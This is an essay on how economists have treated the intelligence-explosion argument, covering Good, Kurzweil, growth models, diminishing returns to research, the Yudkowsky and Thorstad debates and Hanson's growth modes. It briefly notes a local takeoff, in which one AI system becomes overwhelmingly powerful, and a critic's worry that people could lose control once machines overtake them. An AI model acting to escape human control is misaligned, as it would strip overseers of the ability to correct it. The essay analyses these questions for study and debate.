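# Economists and the intelligence explosion: why the argument was long dismissed and what changed

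## The claim and the economics needed to judge it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that each round of progress comes faster than the last. Statisticians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the middle of the twentieth century. Economists study what makes growth speed up or slow down, but they mostly ignored the idea until the 2010s, and many still expect far less from AI than AI researchers do. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. The forecasts differ partly because people make different guesses about the same quantity and partly because they are arguing about different claims.

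### I. J. Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965, in a paper called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". (Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces earlier versions to Alan Turing in 1951 and to Good's own work of 1959.) It has five steps:

1. People build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
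2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors can design better machines still, round after round.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good stated all of this except the fourth step. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that step implicit in Good's passage. The fifth step does not follow from the fourth alone. Suppose each machine improves on the one before it, but the percentage gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The improvement never stops, but the thousandth machine is only about 21% better than the first. Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to build better AI, including cases where the gains soon dwindle.

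So the argument needs a premise about how large the gains are and how long each round takes. Good did not supply one. He came closest in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it had none. In the same essay, he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Much of the economics in the later dispute is an attempt to supply the missing premise, mainly by measuring how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

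The present-day version of the argument, set out by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, requires only machines that can do AI research, whereas Good's required machines that surpass people at everything. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop this loop from accelerating: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They judge the evidence that AI can overcome these frictions preliminary and sometimes mixed. The automation is already well under way, though. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that its AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development on their own in March 2026 and 26%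 by August, with people supervising only in broad terms.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction (flyingpenguin reproduces the passage in *Good 1964*). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did the most to spread it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by further improvements on ever shorter time scales. He called the event "the Singularity", a point at which "our models must be discarded". Economists could do little with a forecast that every model will fail, because it left them nothing to estimate.

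The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a claim that economists could check. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning: income growth depends on labour productivity, labour productivity depends on technical improvement, and a machine with human-level abilities could improve itself, so technical improvement should accelerate, and income growth with it. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil held that the US economy could already grow faster than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was rebounding from the pandemic recession. This is weak evidence against Good's argument, which starts from a machine that nobody had yet built, but better evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that progress in computing leads directly to economic growth. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil replied that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital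 products, which defends his view of the technology but not his claim about GDP growth.

### Three claims

Kurzweil's case runs together three claims, and a reader can accept one without the next.

*AI capability explodes.* For this to happen, AI systems must be able to do AI research, and the gains from that research must outpace its rising difficulty. This does not by itself imply any change in medicine, steel production or wages.

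*Technology in general speeds up.* This claim also assumes that a shortage of thinking is what holds back invention in other fields, which is often untrue. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time. As early as 1962, an editor of the volume that carried Good's essay inserted a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very high-quality artificial intelligence for a very long time.

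For GDP growth to explode, the new technology must also reach most of what people produce and buy, and the output of fast-improving sectors must be able to replace that of slow ones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) objects that the economy "does not run on bits alone" because consumers cannot eat what their phones produce, and production requires labour, energy and materials as well as information.

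Many people accept part of the argument but don't expect explosive economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think the explosion in capabilities is already happening, but call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts more of the argument, including both a coming intelligence explosion and faster science, but doubts that explosive GDP growth will follow.

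The later steps do not strictly depend on the earlier ones, though. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which AI automates ordinary production and others in which it automates research. In the production models, capital "self-replicates", as they put it. Machines make goods, including more machines, and growth usually rises without any AI improving AI. Refuting Good's argument would therefore not settle the question about growth.

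### Growth, steady and explosive

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Economists adjust it for price changes to get real GDP, and often divide that by population to get income per head. "Growth" means the yearly percentage change in real GDP or income per head.

More labour or capital (machines, buildings and software) raises output. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose hours of work rise by 1% in a year, capital by 3% and output by 2.7%. If a third of income goes to capital and two-thirds to labour, the standard method attributes 1 percentage point of the growth to capital and about 0.7 to labour. The remaining point is TFP growth. Economists look for the effects of new technology in TFP growth, although it also includes the effects of better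 management and measurement errors.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. This steadiness is a challenge for anyone who expects AI to break the pattern. According to the blog survival8 (2026), which summarises the growth economist Charles Jones, ideas get harder to find within any class of technology, so each great invention kept growth from falling below 2% but did not raise it above that rate. AI could be the next invention to do this.

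Nordhaus gives a reason to doubt the parallel. Steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a superintelligent machine would replace it. Going from two pilots in a cockpit to one doubles output per pilot, but with no pilots, output per pilot is undefined. Growth has also been less steady over the longer run. *Eureka all day long* (2025) reports that world output grew by 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, by 0.5% from 1700 to 1820 and by 2.8% in the twentieth century. Extrapolating from the last two millennia therefore leads to very different expectations than extrapolating from the American record since 1870.

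Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, however high the rate. In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Ord sets out the equation that economists commonly use for the difference, in which A is the level of technology or AI capability:

dA/dt = kAʳ

When r equals 1, the growth rate stays at k. When r is above 1, every advance raises the growth rate. If r = 2 and growth starts at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Growth theorists call such a path a singularity. Ord suspects that nobody takes the infinity literally; the equation may fit well for a while and then fail as some limit takes effect. Ord also shows that growth can be superexponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, as when dA/dt = A log A.

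Growth is superexponential if its rate rises over time, whether or not it is fast enough to be explosive. If an economy's growth rate rose from 2% to 2.1% to 2.2%, its growth would be superexponential but still too slow to count as explosive. Growth of 30% every year would be explosive but only exponential, because the rate stays constant.

Authors also define explosive growth differently. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as growth ten times faster than today's, or roughly 20% a year for American income per head and nearer 30% for the world economy. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose 2021 report they review, set the threshold at 30% a year for gross world product. Nordhaus speaks of a singularity once growth passes 20%, a looser use of the word than the mathematical one. *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes,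 2026) describes a bet on whether American GDP per head will rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. One such year is much easier to reach than decades of 30% growth, so two people who give different odds of "explosive growth" may differ only in how they define it.

### The elasticity of substitution

Whether fast progress in one input can speed up growth in the whole economy depends on how easily that input can replace the others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

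An example shows how much hangs on it. Let an economy make its output Y from machines K and labour L, with equal weights:

Y = [½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Start with 100 units of each, which gives an output of 100. Then hold labour fixed and multiply the machines. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K times L.)

| | Machines × 10 | Machines × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 182 | 199.8 |
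| σ = 1 | 316 | 3,162 |
| σ = 2 | 433 | about 26,600 |

With σ at 0.5, output can never reach 200, however many machines there are, because labour is scarce and machines cannot take its place. With σ at 2, output has no ceiling, and in the long run it rises almost in step with the number of machines. Nordhaus treats the value of σ as the central question about a singularity. If information is a poor substitute for everything else, both in production and in what consumers buy, then even very rapid improvement in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

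Estimates of σ from past data may not hold in the future. Nordhaus sees no reason why σ should stay constant, and past data describe machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks. A machine that could do all of them would be a close substitute for the worker almost by definition. The dispute is then about whether such a machine is coming and what would remain scarce once it arrived.

### Herbert Simon's precedent

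Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize, published *The Shape of Automation* in the same year as Good's paper. Nordhaus quotes the book's forecast that, within Simon's own time, "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". Simon nevertheless expected "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity".

Some of the reasoning goes back to a 1960 essay by Simon, which Langlois (2002) examines in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon predicted that within much less than twenty-five years, machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. Comparative advantage would determine which work people and machines actually did. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms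 will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. In the 1965 book, Simon added that workers receive almost all the gain from a new technology, because competition passes the cost savings on to wages or interest, and savers readily supply capital at a nearly constant interest rate.

Neither argument bears on the speed of growth. Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but it doesn't limit total output. Nordhaus thinks Simon went wrong by assuming that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant. He also thinks productivity would greatly accelerate if computers could do anything people can.

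Although thinking machines were in prospect, Simon assumed growth of only 3% a year, and his critics at the time worried that even this was more than people could absorb. In a review quoted by A Technology Job Is No Excuse, in *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the economist Robert Heilbroner extended that rate over a century, to an average family income of $224,000, and doubted that demand could keep up. Simon (1966) replied in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that the world's economic problems for the next generation were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

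### Whether economists dismissed the argument

For most of the period, economists neglected the argument rather than considering and rejecting it, so their silence is not evidence against it. Nordhaus found "remarkably little writing on Singularity" in modern macroeconomics and warned readers trained in economics that his account of it would resemble science fiction. The neglect was mutual. In its essay on Kurzweil, the Foundation for American Innovation could not find any economists in the acknowledgements of his two singularity books.

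Some economists did reject explosive growth after analysing it. Nordhaus reports that growth theorists had found unbounded growth in their own equations but set it aside because it required research without diminishing returns and because measured productivity was not accelerating. Those are real reasons, though new data could overturn them. Rinehart (2024) rejects explosive growth more bluntly in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, but still thinks AI can revolutionise the world.

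By 2026 the most common position among economists who write on the subject is doubt about timing. The record is better described as neglect followed by postponement than as dismissal. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), reports that Jones accepts that AI capabilities will continue to grow very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. Rejecting an explosion can be hard to distinguish from expecting a late one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly, restrain the explosion. But Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that on their figures an explosion might still become detectable some time after 2100.

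### A short chronology

- **2001.** Kurzweil publishes the essay with the 3.5% growth figure. The economist Robin Hanson puts machine intelligence into a standard growth model.
- **2005.** Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* appears.
- **2013.** Yudkowsky, an AI-risk writer working outside academic economics, takes up Good's passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.
- **2015–2017.** Nordhaus drafts and revises his tests for an economic singularity and concludes that it is not near.
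- **2017–2018.** Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that automating research could, under certain conditions, raise growth or even produce a singularity.
- **2021.** Davidson, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".
- **2023.** Erdil and Besiroglu publish their review. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American outlet for economists' working papers, issues Trammell and Korinek's.
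- **2024.** Daron Acemoglu, and separately Aghion and Simon Bunel, forecast AI's effect on TFP from the same formula and reach very different results, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out.
- **January 2026.** Jones and Tonetti circulate their paper on weak links. In another NBER paper of that year, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.
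- **August–September 2026.** Ord publishes his mathematics of intelligence explosions. Korinek joins leading computer scientists in Chan and colleagues' warning that one is possible. Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, meanwhile find AI's effect on aggregate productivity small so far.

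## Diminishing returns to research

Good's argument depends on each generation of machines finding the next improvement about as easily as the previous generation found the last one. Economists have a good deal of evidence on human research, and most of it indicates that improvements get harder to find. The implication for machines is less clear, because diminishing returns slow a feedback loop but keep it from accelerating only if returns fall steeply enough.

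### What a feedback loop implies

Let S be the level of some technology, such as AI software, and suppose for now that research effort stays constant. A simple equation for progress is

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

This is Ord's equation with r written as 1 − β. S appears on the right because past discoveries supply better tools for making the next one, but also use up the easiest improvements. β measures the net effect, or the diminishing returns to research. When S rises by 1%, the growth rate that the same effort can achieve falls by about β%. If β is negative, the effect of better tools outweighs the loss of easy improvements, and growth gets easier.

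If S starts at 1, the solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or eᵗ when β is zero. The last three columns show how long each doubling takes.

| β | S at time t | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)², infinite at t = 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0 | eᵗ, exponential | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1 + t, a straight line | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The case of β = 0.5 shows why a feedback loop alone does not imply an explosion. Each advance speeds up the next, in that S gains more units each year than the year before. But each doubling takes longer than the last, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

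In Good's loop, the technology also does the research, which adds another feedback. If effective research effort rises in proportion to S, the right-hand side gains another factor of S, and growth accelerates whenever β is below 1, rather than only when it is below 0. An explosion is then possible with mild diminishing returns but not with severe ones, so the size of β matters more than its sign.

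### Why growth theorists avoided models that explode

Economists call an equation of this kind an ideas production function. It gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of existing ideas. With A for technology, R for the number of researchers and α for a constant, the usual form is

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × R

Paul Romer, who later won the Nobel Prize for this work, published the two models that made ideas central to growth theory. In the 1986 model, knowledge becomes more productive the more of it there is, so growth can keep speeding up. Romer kept growth from accelerating without limit by assuming a maximum rate at which knowledge could grow, however much people invested in it. The 1990 model sets β to zero, so a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth for ever.

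Economists set β to zero because they wanted a model that reproduced the steady growth of the American economy. With constant research effort, growth accelerates towards infinity if β is even slightly below zero and fades if it is slightly above. Economists had a fair reason to distrust the explosive models. If β had been −0.5 and research effort constant, a twentyfold rise in technology since 1870 would have raised growth from 2% a year to about 9%. Nothing like that happened, so models that predicted an explosion seemed mistaken.

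Discarding every model that fails to produce steady growth is a sensible way to choose a model of the past, but it doesn't show that growth must stay steady. The habit also gave theorists little reason to ask what would happen if something other than people did the research.

In the steady models, β is zero and growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers should permanently double the growth rate. Charles Jones (1995) called this prediction "obviously inconsistent" with the data, because the number of scientists and engineers in research had risen exponentially while growth rates stayed flat. According to Jones (2002), these researchers' share of American workers roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about 0.25% to more than 0.75%.

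The repair, which Jones set out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), was to let β be positive. Steady growth then requires research effort that keeps growing:

growth rate of A = growth rate of R ÷ β

If β is 3 and research effort grows by 4.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5%. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on factors the models take as given, above all population growth. A country cannot permanently raise its growth rate by moving more people into research, because it eventually runs out of people to move.

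This result is less discouraging for the argument about AI than it sounds. Jones's equation ties growth to the growth of research effort, and human population would no longer limit that effort if AI could do the research.

### The acceleration before 1900

Growth has not always been steady. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) studied world population back to one million BC using a model with two assumptions. The first is that a larger population produces faster technical progress, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The second is that, until recently, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. Under these assumptions, population and technology reinforce each other, and the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer's tests supported this prediction for most of history.

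*Population Growth and Technological Change* (2019), a blog post named after Kremer's paper, reproduces rough population figures from the economist Brad DeLong: about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. Growth therefore averaged about 0.03% a year over the first nine thousand years and about 0.12% over the next thousand. Because nobody counted these people, a test of exact proportionality on such estimates deserves some suspicion. Kremer also had evidence that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people went on to have faster technical change and population growth.

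If a population's growth rate is proportional to its size P, then dP/dt = cP², and the population becomes infinite at a finite date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a well-known model from 1960 that put the date at 2026. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

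Economists had a good explanation for why the loop stopped. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) describes an economy that passes through three phases. At first, technical progress is slow and population growth absorbs all of its gains. Then technology advances faster than population can follow, and incomes begin to rise. In the third phase, the demographic transition, parents have fewer children and educate them for longer. Higher output then no longer leads to more people, so new ideas no longer increase the number of people who produce ideas.

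The explanation is convincing, but it attributes the break to human fertility, not to the supply of ideas. Machines that do research would restore the link between output and the number of idea-makers, since higher output can always pay for more machines. Kremer's history also shows that growth can accelerate for a very long time when the number of idea-makers rises with technology. It does not show whether β is still low enough for this to happen again. The twentieth-century data are more useful for that question.

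### Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

Alwyn Young, in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, and several other theorists accepted the facts behind Jones's objection but explained them differently. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product. If researchers spread out over more products, the number working on each may stay the same, and so may the growth they achieve. A country's total research effort could then soar while its growth rate stayed flat, even though no individual idea had become harder to find.

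Economists can test this by looking at single products, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They calculated research productivity by dividing a measure of progress, usually a percentage growth rate, by research effort. They mostly measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For diseases, they counted scientific publications or clinical trials instead. If Young was right, research productivity for a single product should stay constant.

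It fell almost everywhere. These figures come from the 2017 working-paper version:

| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
| Wheat yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | × 6 | ÷ 12 |
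| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 |
| Years of life saved, heart disease (trials) | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 |

Research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often just to keep growth constant. It also fell at more than 85% of the listed companies sampled. Among crops, cotton is one of the few exceptions to the decline, since its research productivity rose when Bloom and colleagues counted research on pests and weeds as well as seeds.

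Research productivity for Moore's law declined under every method used to count the industry's relevant spending, with estimates ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold. The reason for the decline is less certain. Transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year, so saying that research productivity fell 18-fold is the same as saying that research spending rose 18-fold. The natural explanation is that ideas became harder to find, but Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be spending more on research that protects their market position and less on research that advances the technology.

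The paper's title is also a little broader than its measure of research productivity, which is percentage growth per researcher. If a fixed team adds exactly one unit of progress every year, its work has not become harder by ordinary standards, but its percentage gain shrinks each year, so its measured productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a more accurate title, "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their measure is still the right one for assessing an intelligence explosion, which needs growth that is exponential or faster.

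Research productivity can fall rapidly even when β is low, and chips are the clearest case. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of only 0.2, the lowest degree of diminishing returns in the study, whereas β for the whole economy is above 3. Research productivity fell so fast because chips improved so much, and the industry could fund that improvement because demand for better chips kept growing. The 18-fold decline in chip research productivity is therefore the study's weakest example to cite against an explosion. A loop with a β of 0.2 would accelerate if better chips raised research effort in proportion.

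### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky addressed diminishing returns in 2013, before these measurements existed. When he announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that he hoped its open problems would inspire work by economists. The central problem was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by using its present ability to improve itself.

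Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the number was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Self-improvement in AI might likewise die away, continue steadily or grow explosively. The comparison shows why a small difference in returns could greatly change the outcome. It doesn't address whether returns fall as the process goes on, which economists have spent most effort on measuring.

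Yudkowsky considered the possibility that returns would diminish steeply. In many computing problems, the number of options to search grows exponentially, so each additional gain may need many times more work than the last. An AI trying to improve itself under those conditions would soon stall. He cited the evolution of the human brain as evidence against this. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign in evolution of steeply diminishing returns to improving brains. He admitted that this was hard to quantify. The evidence also comes from natural selection, which does not search for improvements the way an engineer does.

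Yudkowsky's better argument is that every economic statistic reflects the work of human researchers. All the technological progress in recorded history came from brains of essentially the same design. People used their discoveries to build better tools and hire more colleagues, but never to give themselves faster or larger brains. Yudkowsky drew on a point that economists know well. In 1976 the macroeconomist Robert Lucas warned that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may break down under another, because the policy helped cause it. Moore's law is such a pattern, because it describes what human engineers achieve per calendar year. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips they design, a doubling that took 18 months should be followed by one that takes 9, then 4.5, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months.

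Yudkowsky did not believe those numbers and offered them as a naive extrapolation in the opposite direction from the usual one. He defended a weaker claim, that chips should improve considerably faster once the researchers themselves run on chips. He argued that anyone who denied this would have to assume that difficulty rises so steeply that human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress.

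That last step holds only if human research effort stayed constant, which it did not. Jones's equation shows that an industry can achieve exponential progress despite steep diminishing returns if it keeps hiring researchers. Yudkowsky knew that Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, and he replied that its chips had improved even faster. Later measurements support him on this. With β at 0.2 and the same initial growth rate, the continuous version of his calculation takes 25% longer to reach infinity than it would with no diminishing returns. For the economy as a whole, where β is above 3, the same reasoning gives no explosion.

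He was also willing to believe that science in general had fared much worse than chips. Calling himself a "true cynic", he suspected that exponentially growing investment had produced a roughly constant amount of progress per year. He blamed social factors that dilute the average scientist's contribution; the less cynical hypothesis, in his view, was that later science is harder. The distinction matters because AI researchers might escape bad institutions but would still face the harder problems.

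### Thorstad's case and the answers to it

Thorstad has made the fullest use of the economic evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the strong claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Diminishing returns to research are one of his five reasons for doubting it.

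Thorstad cites evidence from drugs and farming as well as chips. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Thorstad argues that machines would face diminishing returns too, because the exhaustion of easy discoveries "is a feature of problems, not agents". He also argues that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes a large one after many rounds of self-improvement.

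Improvements in AI do get harder to find, but each one also makes the researchers more able. Thorstad wrote in a blog post that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace must slow. A reader objected to this in the comments on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on a web forum. The reader answered that in many coherent models AI research output grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates anyway, and added that the paper itself avoids the mistake. In the paper, Thorstad notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. He takes this as a concession to his side, but it equally shows that diminishing returns do not settle whether growth will be explosive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that automated research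 can offset diminishing returns.

Another of Thorstad's arguments does bear on the size of the effect. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability behaves like this, better computers add little to research effort, and the loop is much weaker than the simple equation assumes. But this argument depends on how performance is measured. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a given gap in points corresponds to the same chance of winning at every level. A player who gains points at a steady rate therefore improves the odds of beating a fixed opponent exponentially. Whether that counts as linear or exponential improvement depends on the purpose the chess player serves, and nobody has a comparable scale for research.

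Critics have also asked why growth must be "sustained" for so long. A defender of the paper replied in the same forum discussion that a brief acceleration produces something like the population growth of 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The critic still objected that people could lose control of events soon after machines overtook them, however growth continued. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, responds similarly to recent philosophical critics, separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and arguing that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad's evidence weakens forecasts of growth over many orders of magnitude much more than it weakens a forecast that AI will speed up AI research for a few years and then run into difficulties.

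### Evidence from human researchers

Every estimate of β comes from research done by people, whose productivity has fallen for at least two reasons. The remaining problems are harder, and people have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now obtain their first patent at a later age and that research teams have grown. A machine that can absorb a whole literature and then be copied would avoid most of this learning time. Thorstad grants the point "a sliver of truth" but expects the hardness of the problems to dominate. The data don't separate the two causes, so the time spent learning could explain a small or large part of the decline.

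They also provide little evidence of what a larger AI workforce would be worth. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* objected that a second copy of an AI system, unlike a second researcher, brings no new ideas or training. The co-author replied that a laboratory that keeps hiring must accept weaker and weaker candidates, whereas one that could copy its best engineer would not, and that the copies could then learn different things. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would share all of that person's blind spots. Both effects are plausible, but no twentieth-century laboratory could have tested either because none could copy its staff.

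A more basic gap is that neither β measures how much research ability a given improvement in AI creates, because no earlier technology did research by itself. The β for chips describes how hard it is to add transistors, and the β for the whole economy describes how hard it is to raise TFP. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on AI software as mixed, but considers it plausible that the returns are high enough for growth that, in theory, accelerates without limit.

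β may also change as a field matures. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so an economist who measured the returns in 1985 would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find. Productivity then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006.

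## Robin Hanson's growth models and his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, disagreed with both most economists and most AI-risk writers. He thought that machines able to do human work could make the world economy double in months or even weeks, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He saw a less than 1% chance that a single AI system would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

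AI-risk writers call that sudden rise of one system a local takeoff. In an economy-wide takeoff, growth may be just as fast, but many firms and countries share the improvements and none gets far ahead of the rest. Good's argument is compatible with either kind of takeoff.

### Growth as a series of modes

Kremer had described long-run growth as one continuous acceleration. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) instead modeled it as long periods of steady exponential growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate.

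Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of which Brad DeLong had built from population figures. Population is a fair guide to output because people lived near subsistence for most of history. Hanson then fitted a combination of exponential curves to the data, minimising errors in the logarithm of output so that a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950.

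The simplest way to combine the curves is to add them up. Each mode is then a separate economy growing at its own constant rate, and the fastest eventually outgrows the others. Four exponentials fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognisable era. It seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson preferred to combine three exponentials with a formula that lets each change be sharp or gradual:

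output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the older mode and y the newer one. The economy switches abruptly if a is large and very slowly if a is close to zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the industrial revolution. Hanson argues that farming displaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other.

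| Mode | Doubling time, preferred fit | Doubling time, sum of four |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| (no clear interpretation) | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Projected next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

In the preferred fit, each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones, which would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. Within six years of the first noticeable change, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had since two million BC. His estimate of when the change would come was much less precise, ranging from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on what he assumed the modes had in common.

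Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth took so long to arrive is that some ways of growing are impossible until the economy is large or dense enough. A new growth mode may also exist for a long time inside the old one. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took about a century to double at that time, but its growth rate later caught up with that of the journals. Hanson thought it suggestive that computer hardware was already doubling every year or two.

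### What two transitions can support

The projection rests on two increases in the growth rate of output, which came with the start of farming and the start of industry. Hanson got a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he conceded that brain size is not obviously comparable with output. The evidence for the hunting mode is also thin. Its doubling time is roughly the average over the period when the population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, and the researchers whose population estimates Hanson used had said only that they could not reject exponential growth in between.

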